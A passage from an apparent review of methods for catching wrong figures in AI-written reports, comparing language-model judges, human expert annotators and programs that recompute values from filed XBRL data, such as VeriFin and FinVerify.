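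Giving the judge the wrong source is a bigger risk. When the judge received a source for a different question, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source. Someone could easily supply last year's 10-K by mistake, and it would look plausible.

None of these tests is specific to numbers. The results for shortened sources and news summaries come from a single judge, and no person checked the automatic scoring. The LLM-AggreFact result is the strongest because it is based on human labels and held for all three judges.

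### When a model acts on the verdict

Some systems send the judge's report back to the model that wrote the text and prompt it to revise. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. A judge reported apparent errors, the original model revised its response, and the program checked the constraints again. They repeated the experiment with arithmetic word problems.

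| | Constraints met | Arithmetic solutions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 88% |
| Judge without the instruction or problem | 70% | 85% |
| Judge with the instruction or problem | 88% | 86% |
| Bare request to revise | 87% | 69% |
| Report from the checking program | 90% | 91% |

A judge that could not see the constraints therefore did more harm than no judge. Revisions based on its reports fixed about as many constraints as revisions based on the bare request (90 against 98), but they broke 331 constraints that the responses had already met, compared with 56 for the bare request. On a subset of 300 responses, repeating the process reduced the share of constraints met from 85% to 68% after three rounds.

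In the 70% result, the judge saw only the response. A deployed judge would normally see the user's request too, so Kumar and colleagues ran another test on the subset of 300 responses, hiding only the constraints from the judge. The share of constraints met fell by 8 points. They describe this as nearly the same damage, but the share had fallen by 12 points on the same subset when the judge saw only the response.

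The arithmetic column is closer to checking figures, and there the bare request did the most harm, leading the model to spoil 69 of 265 correct solutions. Even the judge that was given the problem did slightly more harm than good, although a different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, raised the share of correct solutions by 6 points. The revising model was small (Llama 3.1 8B), and a stronger one might keep its correct answers. Still, asking a model to "double-check the numbers" in an earnings summary without giving it the filing could introduce errors.

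### Judging altered numbers

Few experiments test how well language models judge numerical errors alone. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) damaged texts in five ways, including changing their numbers by random amounts, and asked a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B to choose between each damaged text and the original. The model chose the original 82% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili. When KC swapped the order of the two texts, the model gave the same verdict for only 63% of the English pairs.

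BabelJudge is weak evidence about how well a language model judges numbers. KC reports no separate score for the altered numbers and used only ten texts per language, some of which may contain no numbers. The judge also had no source to check against, so when two texts differed only in a number, it had little basis for choosing between them.

Two numbers in the paper are wrong. The text gives the judge's average reliability as 0.614, but the four scores in the table average 0.665. It also gives the gap between Hindi (0.714) and Swahili (0.550) as 23 points, but the gap is 16 points, or 23% of the Hindi score.

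Aarnes and Setty (2025) ran a more informative test in *NumPert*. They took true claims, each with written evidence, from fact-checking websites and changed the numbers. Some changes made the claim false, while others, such as rounding "1,025 dollars" to "about 1000 dollars", left it true. The table shows how often two of the models gave the right verdict.

| Change to a true claim | Right verdict | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
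|---|---|---|---|
| None | True | 76% | 83% |
| Rounded, with "about" added | True | 75% | 61% |
| Random number with as many digits | False | 89% | 97% |
| Different number, written in words | False | 86% | 84% |
| Minus sign added to a percentage | False | 33% | 55% |

Both models caught most of the random replacements, which similarity scores tend to miss. They were much worse at detecting a reversed sign, although that result covers only 51 claims. They also rejected many true claims, and Gemini did so more often after harmless rounding.

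Adding examples of altered claims to the instructions raised the share of reversed signs that one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash caught from 59% to 88%. But it also lowered the share of unaltered true claims the model accepted from 72% to 63%. The examples seem to have made the model more likely to reject claims in general, as well as better at detecting errors.

Those models are now more than a year old. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) tested a newer one, GPT-6 Luna, on results tables from two machine-learning papers. He, Liu and Chen planted 553 faults, each making a claim about the table false, for example by swapping the results of two methods. The model received the claim and the relevant values, and had to name a comparison that the fault had affected.

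The judge found 342 of the faults, or 62%. That figure understates its ability, because in 127 of the 211 misses it correctly rejected the claim but pointed to a different discrepancy. Other misses were real errors, such as upholding a claim that favoured a method scoring 84.75 over a rival scoring 84.77.

Scored only on whether it accepted or rejected each claim, the judge was right in 458 of 504 cases (91%). But 485 of the claims were false, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 96%. The judge wrongly rejected none of the 19 true claims, but 19 is too few to show that such false alarms are rare. A fixed program got all 504 cases right, but only after He and colleagues supplied each claim as a precise rule.

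Real documents are harder to check because nobody has picked out the relevant claim and values in advance. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) and *FinVerBench* (2026) test models on errors in financial documents.

### Controls and calculators

Payzun and colleagues of Prometeia, a financial software and consulting company, conclude that a judge should be "a structured evaluator, not a source of truth". They want banks to give judges detailed rubrics, keep the model version fixed and use several judges from different model families. If the judges disagree, an expert should decide. Judges can also agree and be wrong, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, so banks should run rule-based checks as well.

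This position paper is based on experience in financial institutions and reports no experiment. But He and colleagues found the kind of instability it warns about. They ran GPT-6 Luna five times on each of the 504 cases, and it gave the same verdict all five times in only 396.

A model judge can pass arithmetic to a calculator, which would correctly compute the 8.15% increase from 57,467 to 62,151. He et al. gave a version of their judge a calculator, and it found 319 faults, fewer than the 342 found without one. But the judge called the calculator in only 44 of its 504 first runs, and 37 of those stopped because the exchange became too long. The experiment therefore mostly shows that a judge may ignore an optional tool, not that calculators are useless.

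Findeis and colleagues tested tools more directly, using a system that decides which tools suit an answer, runs them, and gives the results to a model that picks the better of two answers. Running code helped most when the answers were computer programs, raising one judge's accuracy from 38% to 72%. Web search raised a simple GPT-4o judge from 63% to 81% on long factual answers, but more detailed instructions alone raised it to 78%.

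Giving the judges tools had mixed results in mathematics. On 116 word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the judges with tools scored only about 56%, where guessing would score 50%, and a judge with detailed instructions but no tools did better. On another set of math problems, the judges with tools did better than that same judge.

Training a judge to run code may help where access to code tools alone does not. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents *TIR-Judge*, which learns by trial and error to run code while judging. It beat strong judges that reason only in text by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and up to 7.7% when comparing pairs.

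A judge with a calculator still has to choose the inputs and the formula. If it divided the rise in Apple's operating expenses by the new total instead of the old one, it would get 7.5% and flag the correct 8.2% as an error, even though the division was correct. A developer can prevent this by fixing the inputs and the formula in advance, but then a program can do the whole calculation without a judge.

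## Keeping expert readers as the standard

A person with the source open usually decides whether a model judge's verdicts are right. Kumar and colleagues could score their three judges on LLM-AggreFact only because people had already labelled its claims. Testing automatic tracing also requires human labels. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a program that traces the numbers in AI-written papers to their source files, and two people labelled claims by hand to test it. On the 48 claims that both labelled, their agreement was 0.89 on kappa, a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

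### Knowledge and responsibility

An expert knows what a figure should mean. An accountant, for example, would know to ask whether Gap's 37.4% gross margin was the adjusted or the reported figure. Some errors involve no wrong digits. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) gives the example of a basketball report that praises the Memphis Grizzlies and continues with "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". This implies that Thomas played for Memphis, but he scored his 15 points for the other team.

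People can also take responsibility for the result, as executives do when they certify a 10-K, and a language model can't certify it for them. This is a good reason to have a named person approve an earnings report, but it doesn't show that reading is an effective way to find wrong figures.

### Marking each error in a basketball report

Thomson and Reiter made careful reading a repeatable procedure by asking annotators to mark each error, assign it to one of six categories and supply the correction. Earlier studies, such as Reiter and Belz's work on weather forecasts, had usually asked people to rate the accuracy of a whole text. A developer can't tell from a low rating which figures are wrong or how many errors there are.

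They tried this on 21 basketball reports, averaging 289 words, that three neural systems had generated from game statistics.

| Category | Example | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect number | A first-half score of 59–42 that was really 46–52 | 184 |
| Incorrect name | Monday instead of Wednesday | 105 |
| Incorrect word | "Out-scored", for a team that was behind | 80 |
| Context error | A true statement that implies a player was on the wrong team | 19 |
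| Not checkable | A player's scoring average "on the season so far" | 6 |
| Other | Nonsense | 3 |

For another 21 errors, no category won a majority. That makes 418 errors in total, or about 20 per report.

The annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Eighteen people tried a qualifying test that required finding at least 70% of the known errors in a sample text. Ten made no real effort, four failed, and one passed but declined the job. The remaining three, who all played or watched basketball regularly, each annotated every report. They were knowledgeable fans rather than professionals. Thomson and Reiter suggest hiring annotators directly for technical fields such as medicine.

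Each report took an annotator 20 to 30 minutes. Paying three annotators cost about $30 per report, and a researcher also spent half an hour on each one. At that pace, a 3,000-word earnings report would take each annotator more than four hours, and accountants charge more than the $20 an hour these annotators earned.

Agreement on the type of error was high, with a kappa of 0.79. All three annotators agreed on 124 of the 184 number errors. In another 42, one annotator marked nothing, usually because he had missed the error.

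Other disagreements have no single right answer, so an error count depends partly on the rules for counting. If a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points and six rebounds that belong to Solomon Hill, an annotator can correct one name or two numbers. Thomson and Reiter told annotators to choose the version with fewer errors. The claim that Apple's operating expenses were $57,467 million in fiscal 2025 is also ambiguous, since either the figure or the year could be the mistake.

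### How much did the annotators miss?

Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, measured the three annotators' performance on a larger set of 90 reports. Each annotator found between 82% and 87% of the errors on the final list, and any two together found at least 95%.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because an error normally went on the list only if at least two of the three annotators had marked it. Any pair was therefore almost certain to include someone who had found it, and the individual average could hardly have fallen below two-thirds. Errors that all three missed were not counted. If the annotators worked independently and all errors were equally hard to find, the individual results would imply a true recall of about 76%.

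The evidence on false alarms is better. Four people rechecked the doubtful cases, and 92% to 98% of the errors each annotator had reported turned out to be real. Three of the four were the original annotators, so the check was not fully independent.

Thomson and colleagues also planted 355 simple errors in 40 human-written reports, for example by shifting a number by up to about 30% or replacing a player's name with a teammate's. At least two of the three annotators found 94% of them. This is the strongest evidence for human checking, because the researchers knew in advance where the errors were.

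The annotators also found 63 errors made by the human writers, about 1.6 per report, not counting claims they couldn't check. One writer swapped the digits in 34 minutes of playing time and wrote 43, the same kind of error as writing $61,251 million for $62,151 million.

### Four teams against the annotators

Thirty dollars per text is too much for a developer who wants to test a system every day. In 2021 Thomson and Reiter therefore invited other researchers to reproduce the human annotations more cheaply. *Generation Challenges* (Thomson and Reiter, 2021) reports the results. Four teams took part, and Laval University entered twice, with and without a human annotator. The teams developed their methods on 60 annotated reports, then tried to find the 622 errors in 30 new ones. Precision here is the share of "error" verdicts that were correct.

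| Entry | Recall, all errors | Precision, all errors | Recall, numbers | Precision, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laval, program and one annotator | 84% | 88% | 86% | 88% |
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | 69% | 76% | 78% | 75% |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 52% | 49% | 70% | 42% |
| Laval, program alone | 50% | 33% | 44% | 35% |
| Eurecom | 8% | 31% | 21% | 33% |

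The best automatic entry, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, first used rules to turn the game data into simple true sentences. It then picked the ones most similar to the sentence being checked and passed them, along with that sentence, to a language model trained to mark errors.

All the automatic entries missed the same 84 errors. Only 27 of these were simple, such as giving one player another's statistics. Another 26 were in comparisons between the two teams, often of their scores at half-time. The game data listed points by quarter, so a program had to add up two quarters for each team before comparing them. Fourteen more involved phrases such as "the only other Net to reach double figures", which a checker can test only by checking the whole team's statistics and the earlier sentences of the report. The best automatic entry looked at one sentence at a time and could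 not do this. The rest needed data from other games or described groups of players.

A program that only looks up values could not check Apple's 8.2% either, because that too takes a calculation.

These scores are dated, because both the programs and the systems that wrote the reports are older than ChatGPT. A text with 20 errors also gives a checker many to find, but Thomson and Reiter thought a usable system would need to make fewer than one error per report. Some current products are closer to that. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 medical notes by three AI scribes, which are programs that write up a doctor's consultation, and confirmed at least one failure of some kind in 31% of them. Rarer errors are good for patients and investors, but they probably make a human checker's job harder, because someone who has found nothing in the last 50 reports has little reason to read the next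 one closely.

### Planted errors in papers and spreadsheets

The basketball annotators only had to find errors. Most expert readers are also judging the whole document, and they miss many more errors.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three altered papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They caught biased randomisation more often than any other error, but more than 60% of those who did not reject the paper missed it. Training two groups of reviewers during the study made little difference. Cochrane, a health research organisation, later reviewed the research and also concluded that training may improve error detection only slightly.

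A reviewer who missed errors of method might still notice a wrong figure, such as a misplaced decimal point. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a study in which the task was closer to checking a text against its data. Reviewers read a made-up manuscript with deliberate errors, and 68% of them missed that the results did not support the conclusions.

Language models now do well at a similar task. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. These results make it hard to treat an ordinary peer review as the standard for an automatic check. They don't prove that AI reviewers are better than human ones, because the papers and errors differed from those in the BMJ study and Litvak did not count false alarms.

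Spreadsheets are closer to company accounts. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) reviewed nine inspection experiments with more than 1,000 participants, who found 60% of the errors on average. In a 2004 study of experienced spreadsheet developers, fewer than 60% of the participants caught even the easiest errors, and nobody found all 14. Panko also cites a 1993 experiment in which people with more spreadsheet experience worked faster but found no more errors. This result counts against using experts as the standard, although experience with spreadsheets is different from knowledge of the business they describe.

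Adding readers helps, but less than one might hope. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) asked 60 students to look for eight errors in a spreadsheet, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals caught 63% of the errors and groups caught 83%. The groups only pooled what their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had caught. If the students' misses had been independent, pooling would have caught about 95%, so they must often have missed the same errors.

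The report from the first section has 200 figures, each 99% likely to be right. If readers did equally well on such reports and corrected every error they found, one reader would raise the share of error-free reports from 13% to about 48%, and a group of three would raise it to about 71%.

Wrong figures are hard to catch largely because they are plausible. To reject $57,467 million, a reader has to find the right table, row and column and then check the date at the top. They have to do the same for every correct figure, because they can't tell in advance which ones are wrong. The basketball annotators' 94% suggests that people can find wrong figures when paid to do this tedious work, though the errors planted for them were also simpler than many in the spreadsheet studies.

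### Trust in fluent drafts

A well-written draft may tempt readers to skip that work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "automation bias", the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount contrary information. People may overlook signs of an error or assume that the system knows better than they do. The effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether the user is accountable for the result, which gives some support to the argument from responsibility.

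*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes between accepting wrong information from an AI and failing to notice a problem that the AI missed. An editor makes the first mistake by leaving an incorrect figure, such as $57,467 million, in an AI-written draft, and the second by letting it through because an AI checker didn't flag it.

People can also be suspicious of AI writing. The same paper cites experiments in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated. But general suspicion doesn't help a reader find which of 200 figures is wrong.

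Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Only 11% thought AI results were very trustworthy, and about three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time. People who check some of the time may still leave most figures unchecked, and they may overstate how careful they are. Kelley and colleagues also note that there is little research on how people check AI output in everyday settings.

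In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers who overrated the AI that had drafted a text saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the extra errors they missed took up 135 minutes later. That calculation assumes that each missed error takes up 600 minutes. If the figure were below about 95 minutes, the lighter checking would have saved time overall. Reviewers caught 89% of the planted figures that belonged to another company, because these left a duplicate in the draft, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of planted error. The reviewers appear to have been language models, so these rates may not apply to people.

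The drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, but that is too small a sample to justify dropping the review. Even if the briefs count as independent, the result shows only that the error rate is probably below 2.1%. To show that fewer than one brief in 1,000 contains an error, a company would need about 3,000 clean audits.

### Making review faster

Defenders of human review reply that better tools can reduce the labour. In Laval University's 2021 entry, a program marked suspicious words and one annotator then confirmed or corrected the marks. Garneau and Lamontagne (2021) report in *Shared Task in Evaluating Accuracy* that this took 10 to 15 minutes per text, while the original procedure took each of three annotators about 30 minutes.

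Much of the saving came from using one person instead of three. Garneau and Lamontagne also acknowledge that they never compared annotators with and without the marks, so nobody knows how much the program contributed. Only about a third of its marks were correct, and the annotator had to discard the rest.

Practice may have mattered more. The annotator started with little knowledge of basketball and needed several reports to learn that "led the bench" refers to players who did not start the game. Recall rose from 66% on the first 60 reports to 84% on the next 30, and precision rose from 49% to 88%. Garneau and Lamontagne attribute the improvement to growing knowledge of the subject, and the improvement is fairly good evidence that expertise helps.

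In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) ran the controlled comparison that the Laval entry lacked. They linked the numbers in basketball summaries to the game statistics, so readers could hover over a number to see which statistic it came from. Unlike a "verified" mark, these links still require the reader to check the number.

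Sixty people each judged four summaries, two with links and two without. Some summaries were correct, and in others the researchers had replaced one statistic with another whose value differed by at most 2. Participants earned a reward for each right answer.

With the links, people took 20% less time on average to decide and rated the task 14% easier, but they were no better at finding errors. They also felt 5% more confident in their answers, which could be a problem if confident reviewers check less.

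This result is more striking because the researchers swapped the link along with the number when they planted errors, so a reader who hovered over a wrong figure would have seen that it came from the wrong statistic. Other aids may do better. Kelley and colleagues mention several that often improved error detection or speed, including warnings and interfaces that guide users through verification. For links, the only measured gain is in time. If it carried over to a four-hour review, it would save about 48 minutes.

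## Recomputing each figure from filed data

Much of the work of checking an earnings report is mechanical. Supporters of recomputation argue that a program should do it, because a figure such as Apple's operating expenses has one true value that a program can look up or calculate. Given the same inputs and formula, the program always returns the same verdict, whereas a model judge's verdict can change between runs.

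The hard part is deciding which value to look up and which formula to apply.

### Early checks against a table

*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) checks computer-written basketball reports against each game's statistics. A program pairs the names and numbers in a sentence, and a trained classifier predicts how each pair is related. From "The Atlanta Hawks defeated the Miami Heat, 103-95", the program can extract the relation "Miami Heat, points, 95" and look for it in the game's table. A report-writing system's score is the share of extracted relations that match the table.

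This score ranked systems very differently from BLEU. A simple system that filled in templates got 99% of its relations right and the best neural system got 71%, but the neural system had the higher BLEU score (14.5 against 6.9). But the classifier recovers only about 60% of the relations that the statistics support, so the program may never check many of the figures. Even in reports by professional writers, only 92% of the extracted relations matched the table, though some of the other 8% were probably the classifier's mistakes.

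A cruder check ignores the relations and looks only for the numbers. *ECTSum* (Mukherjee, Bohra and colleagues, 2022) tested systems that summarise earnings calls, in which executives present a company's results. Its Num-Prec score is the share of the numbers in a summary that also appear in the transcript. LED, the existing system with the best ROUGE and BERTScore results, scored 0.68, so about a third of its numbers were not in the transcript. Systems that copy whole sentences score 1.00 automatically.

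Num-Prec takes almost no compute and catches invented figures. But it is the same digit search that would miss four of the five false Apple sentences, and it would flag the correct 8.2% because Apple's table gives only 8%. Mukherjee and colleagues also describe a summary in which their own system made an earnings-per-share forecast wrong by leaving out the word "adjusted", without changing any digits.

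### Matching value, unit, period and entity

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that splits an answer into single claims, sorts them into six types and checks each type differently. For a stated figure, the system extracts the value, unit, period and entity and compares them with the cells of the filing's tables. For a calculated figure, such as a margin, it picks one of 47 formula templates, takes the inputs from the tables and redoes the calculation. If it finds no relevant evidence, it labels the claim "unverifiable" instead of assuming that the claim is right.

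FinGround found 90% of the errors in claims from 1,200 answers by two older OpenAI models, and 93% of the claims it flagged were actual errors. It also rewrites the claims it rejects. Sorting the claims by type seems to help, since without it the share of unsupported claims left in FinGround's answers to one set of financial questions rose from 3.6% to 7.2%.

FinGround's recall fell to 71% on 50 claims whose figures were wrong by no more than 5%. The transposed digits in $61,251 million are an error of 1.4%, within that range. An exact comparison would always catch them, but FinGround uses trained language models to match claims with evidence and produce the verdict.

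The tolerance for calculated figures is also either too strict or too loose. FinGround accepts a figure within 0.5% of its own result. If that means 0.5% of the result, FinGround would reject Apple's correct growth rate of 8.2%, because rounding 8.15% up to 8.2% changes it by 0.6%. If it means half a percentage point, any growth rate from 7.7% to 8.6% would pass.

Guo and colleagues also ran a four-week pilot in which 24 analysts at a financial firm put 1,847 questions to the system. The analysts reported 27 errors that the system had missed, more than half of them in calculated figures whose inputs it had failed to retrieve. The true number is probably higher, since analysts could report only the errors they noticed. The analysts particularly liked explanations that showed the source's figure beside the answer's, such as "Source says $4.2B but answer says $4.8B".

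### How VeriFin reaches a verdict

VeriFin, a method Hall and colleagues published in August 2026, treats the answer as an untrusted claim and computes the expected value without using it. A fixed program then compares the two. One of their test questions is what Apple's total operating expenses were in fiscal 2025.

VeriFin first retrieves evidence from the relevant filing only, so it cannot pick up another company's figures. It searches for each line item the calculation needs, along with the period and statement type, and favours table rows whose labels match exactly. Here it should find the rows for research and development and for selling, general and administrative expense.

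A language model then reads the question and the evidence and writes a plan. The plan lists the metric, the formula and its source, the inputs, the units and the periods. For Apple, the plan should be to add the two kinds of expense for fiscal 2025, in millions of dollars.

The values themselves come from the XBRL data. For each input, a program looks for a filed fact with the right concept, period and unit. It has three ways to identify the concept:

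- the filing's calculation links, in which a company records which items add up to a total
- a registry of 126 common financial concepts
- a comparison of the row's label with the labels of XBRL concepts

If the language model misread 34,550 as 34,500, the filed value would normally replace the misreading. If no fact fits, VeriFin abstains.

The formula must also come from a source other than the language model. VeriFin accepts an operation stated in the question, the filing's calculation links, a registry of 59 metrics compiled partly from CFA Institute teaching materials, or a definition in the filing's text. If none of these supplies a complete and unambiguous formula, VeriFin abstains. Apple's total comes from the calculation links.

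VeriFin then writes the facts, the formula and the claim as constraints. If x₁ and x₂ are the two kinds of expense and v is the expected total, all in millions of dollars, the constraints are:

x₁ = 34,550

x₂ = 27,601

v = x₁ + x₂

|v − 62,151| ≤ 0.5

It passes these to Z3, a solver that determines whether mathematical conditions can all hold at once. The first three lines give v = 62,151, which satisfies the fourth, so the verdict is "verified". If the claim were $61,251 million, the last line would require v to be within 0.5 of 61,251. No value of v could then satisfy all four lines, and the verdict would be "violated". Z3 can also report which constraints conflict, so an editor can see the filed values and the formula behind a rejection.

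The tolerance of 0.5 means half a unit in the last digit that the filing reports. For a percentage with one decimal place, it is 0.05 percentage points. Apple's growth rate is 8.151% before rounding, 0.049 points below 8.2%, so the claim just passes. Taken literally, though, the rule is stricter than ordinary writing and would reject "$62.2 billion", a correct rounding of Apple's total, for being $49 million too high.

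VeriFin would also reject the false Apple sentences with the wrong unit, period or concept, as long as the plan was right. It could miss the error in "Operating expenses fell 8.2%". VeriFin checks numerical answers to questions, so another program must first turn each sentence of a report into a question and an answer. If that program left out "fell" and gave only "8.2%" as the answer, VeriFin would approve it.

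### Why the formula must come from the filing

A calculation can be wrong even when its arithmetic is correct. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar checker and gives an example from Texas Instruments. When asked for the company's total current assets in fiscal 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered $8,946 million, the sum of four items in the filing: cash, short-term investments, accounts receivable and prepaid expenses.

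A checker that only redid this addition would approve the answer, because it couldn't tell that an item was missing. The company's calculation links, which show what belongs in the total, list a fifth item, inventories of $4,804 million. Including it brings the total to $13,750 million.

Wrong answers seldom come from faulty arithmetic. Guan and colleagues classified 190 wrong answers by financial agents, which are language models that search filings and run calculations. They attributed 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, 32 to a wrong definition, method or interpretation, and only 2 to arithmetic, signs or accounting identities. A language model assigned each category in a single call and no person checked the labels, but a few labeling mistakes could not explain so wide a gap.

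The Z3 solver probably contributes little to accuracy. Adding two numbers and comparing the result with a third takes one line of code, and Guan and colleagues say they used direct recomputation instead of Z3 for questions like the one about Apple. Z3 is mainly useful here for showing which facts a wrong answer contradicts.

### Zero false accepts

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six language models to three sets of questions. The first, XBRLFiling, is their set of 600 blanked-out totals. The other two are 67 numerical questions they chose from FinanceBench, which asks about SEC filings, and 403 from TAT-DQA, which uses the tables and text of financial reports. In all 18 combinations of model and question set, VeriFin accepted no answer that they knew to be wrong.

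For four of the models, they compared it with three other checks. The first was a model judge given the question, the retrieved evidence and the answer. The second, from *FinDVer* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2024), retrieves the ten most relevant passages or tables from a filing and asks a language model to reason step by step before giving a verdict. The third was VerifierFC, from *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o-mini writes ten separate lines of reasoning about a claim and a smaller trained model picks the most convincing one. VerifierFC was designed for real-world claims, such as those in politics, rather than for company filings.

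The table gives the number of wrong answers that each check accepted.

| Answers from | Check | XBRLFiling | FinanceBench | TAT-DQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Model judge | 87 | 23 | 44 |
| Qwen3-30B | FinDVer | 34 | 15 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B | VerifierFC | 27 | 5 | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B | VeriFin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Model judge | 1 | 9 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | FinDVer | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | VerifierFC | 0 | 11 | 19 |
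| GPT-5.5 | VeriFin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of correct answers accepted also matters. The comparison is clearest for Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model. Some of these XBRLFiling counts are derived from the published percentages.

| Check | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 166 | 202 | 87 | 145 | 0 |
| VeriFin | 304 | 63 | 0 | 231 | 2 |

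VeriFin did better on both counts. It let through 83% more correct answers than the judge and none of the wrong ones.

The judge may have been a weak baseline, though. It accepted about 97% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B on XBRLFiling but only 38% of those from Qwen3-30B. Hall and colleagues do not name the judge model. Each model may have judged its own answers, which would explain the difference. If so, a stronger judge might have done much better.

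The published percentages imply that the judge accepted 66 of GPT-5.5's 67 FinanceBench answers and nearly all of its TAT-DQA answers. Accepting almost every answer is reasonable when most are right, but it also lets wrong answers through.

Zero false accepts is weaker evidence when VeriFin accepts few answers. On FinanceBench, it accepted only ten of Llama 3.1 8B's answers. All ten were correct, but the 95% confidence interval for its precision runs from 69% to 100%. On XBRLFiling, it accepted 560 of GPT-5.5's answers, all correct, and the interval starts at 99.3%. Even at 99.3% precision, 200 accepted figures would contain more than one error on average.

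Across all 18 settings, VeriFin accepted 3,025 answers known to be correct and none known to be wrong. That is impressive, but the results are not independent because the six models answered the same 1,070 questions.

### Correct answers that VeriFin rejects

VeriFin caught all three of GPT-5.5's wrong answers on XBRLFiling but also rejected 37 correct ones, so only 3 of its 40 "violated" verdicts were right. A program that accepted everything would have been right 99.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for VeriFin.

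That comparison is a little unfair, since the check is meant to find the three errors. At the same rate, an error-free report with 200 figures would produce about 12 false alarms. Looking up those 12 would still be far less work than checking all 200, but an editor who finds that nearly every alarm is false may stop looking them up.

Hall and colleagues traced some of the false alarms to the way VeriFin had set up the problem. In one case, it checked a correct figure for fiscal 2025 against facts for fiscal 2026. In another, it mistook the net value of property and equipment, from which the company had already subtracted depreciation, for the gross value, and wrongly adjusted it for depreciation. Z3 correctly solved both problems as VeriFin had set them up.

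The number of false alarms also varied by model. VeriFin rejected 37 correct answers from GPT-5.5 but 73 from Qwen2.5-7B, even though Qwen2.5-7B gave far fewer correct answers. VeriFin approved GPT-5.5's correct answers to 560 questions, which left only 40 others. So at least 33 of the 73 rejections were on questions where it accepted GPT-5.5's correct answer. This could not happen if the expected value depended only on the question and the filing.

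One possible reason is that a language model writes the plan, and the plan changed between runs. Another is that the grading allowed looser rounding than VeriFin does, so some answers marked "correct" were slightly off. Hall and colleagues mention disagreements caused by rounding but do not count them. If the plans did change, the verdicts are less repeatable than the solver's arithmetic.

### Questions close to the method

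VeriFin abstained on fewer than 3% of the XBRLFiling answers from any model. On the other two question sets it abstained far more often.

| Answers from | Abstentions, XBRLFiling | Abstentions, FinanceBench | Abstentions, TAT-DQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 51% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.3% | 22% | 20% |
| Fin-o1-8B | 1% | 18% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 19% | 20% |
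| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 30% | 20% |

The difference probably arises because Hall and colleagues built the XBRLFiling questions from the calculation links in companies' filings, which are also one of VeriFin's main sources of formulas. A suitable formula therefore nearly always exists, and its result matches the reference answer by design. XBRLFiling is a fair test of whether VeriFin can find the right facts and apply a known formula, but it provides little evidence of whether VeriFin could find the formula for an analyst's question.

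FinanceBench is a better test of that, but VeriFin's registry was also partly tailored to it. Of the registry's 59 metrics, 19 are specific to FinanceBench, and some definitions come from the benchmark's own questions. VeriFin still abstained on at least 18% of the answers. It would probably abstain more often on a new set of questions for which the registry had no tailored entries.

Many of VeriFin's abstentions had little to do with missing data. In several cases that Hall and colleagues reviewed, the filing contained the necessary values, but VeriFin could not connect them to the concepts in the question. Abstaining is better than guessing, but someone still has to check the figures VeriFin leaves unverified. Abstaining also explains part of its clean record. On TAT-DQA, VeriFin rejected only about a dozen of GPT-5.5's wrong answers, of which there were at least 31, and apparently kept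 the rest out by abstaining.

### A second team's test

FinVerify, which Guan and colleagues published in November 2026, is the closest thing to an outside test of recomputation. They downloaded the SEC filings again and ran their own checker on the Claude Haiku 4.5 answers that Hall and colleagues had released, without using VeriFin's formulas or verdicts.

| Question set | Check | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Abstained |
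|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | VeriFin | 455 | 46 | 0 | 7 |
| XBRLFiling | FinVerify | 484 | 17 | 1 | 4 |
| XBRLFiling | Model judge | 254 | 247 | 4 | 3 |
| FinanceBench | VeriFin | 28 | 9 | 0 | 13 |
| FinanceBench | FinVerify | 29 | 6 | 4 | 17 |
| FinanceBench | Model judge | 23 | 22 | 10 | 0 |

On XBRLFiling, FinVerify made one false accept and 17 false rejections, against VeriFin's 46. Most of VeriFin's false alarms were therefore avoidable.

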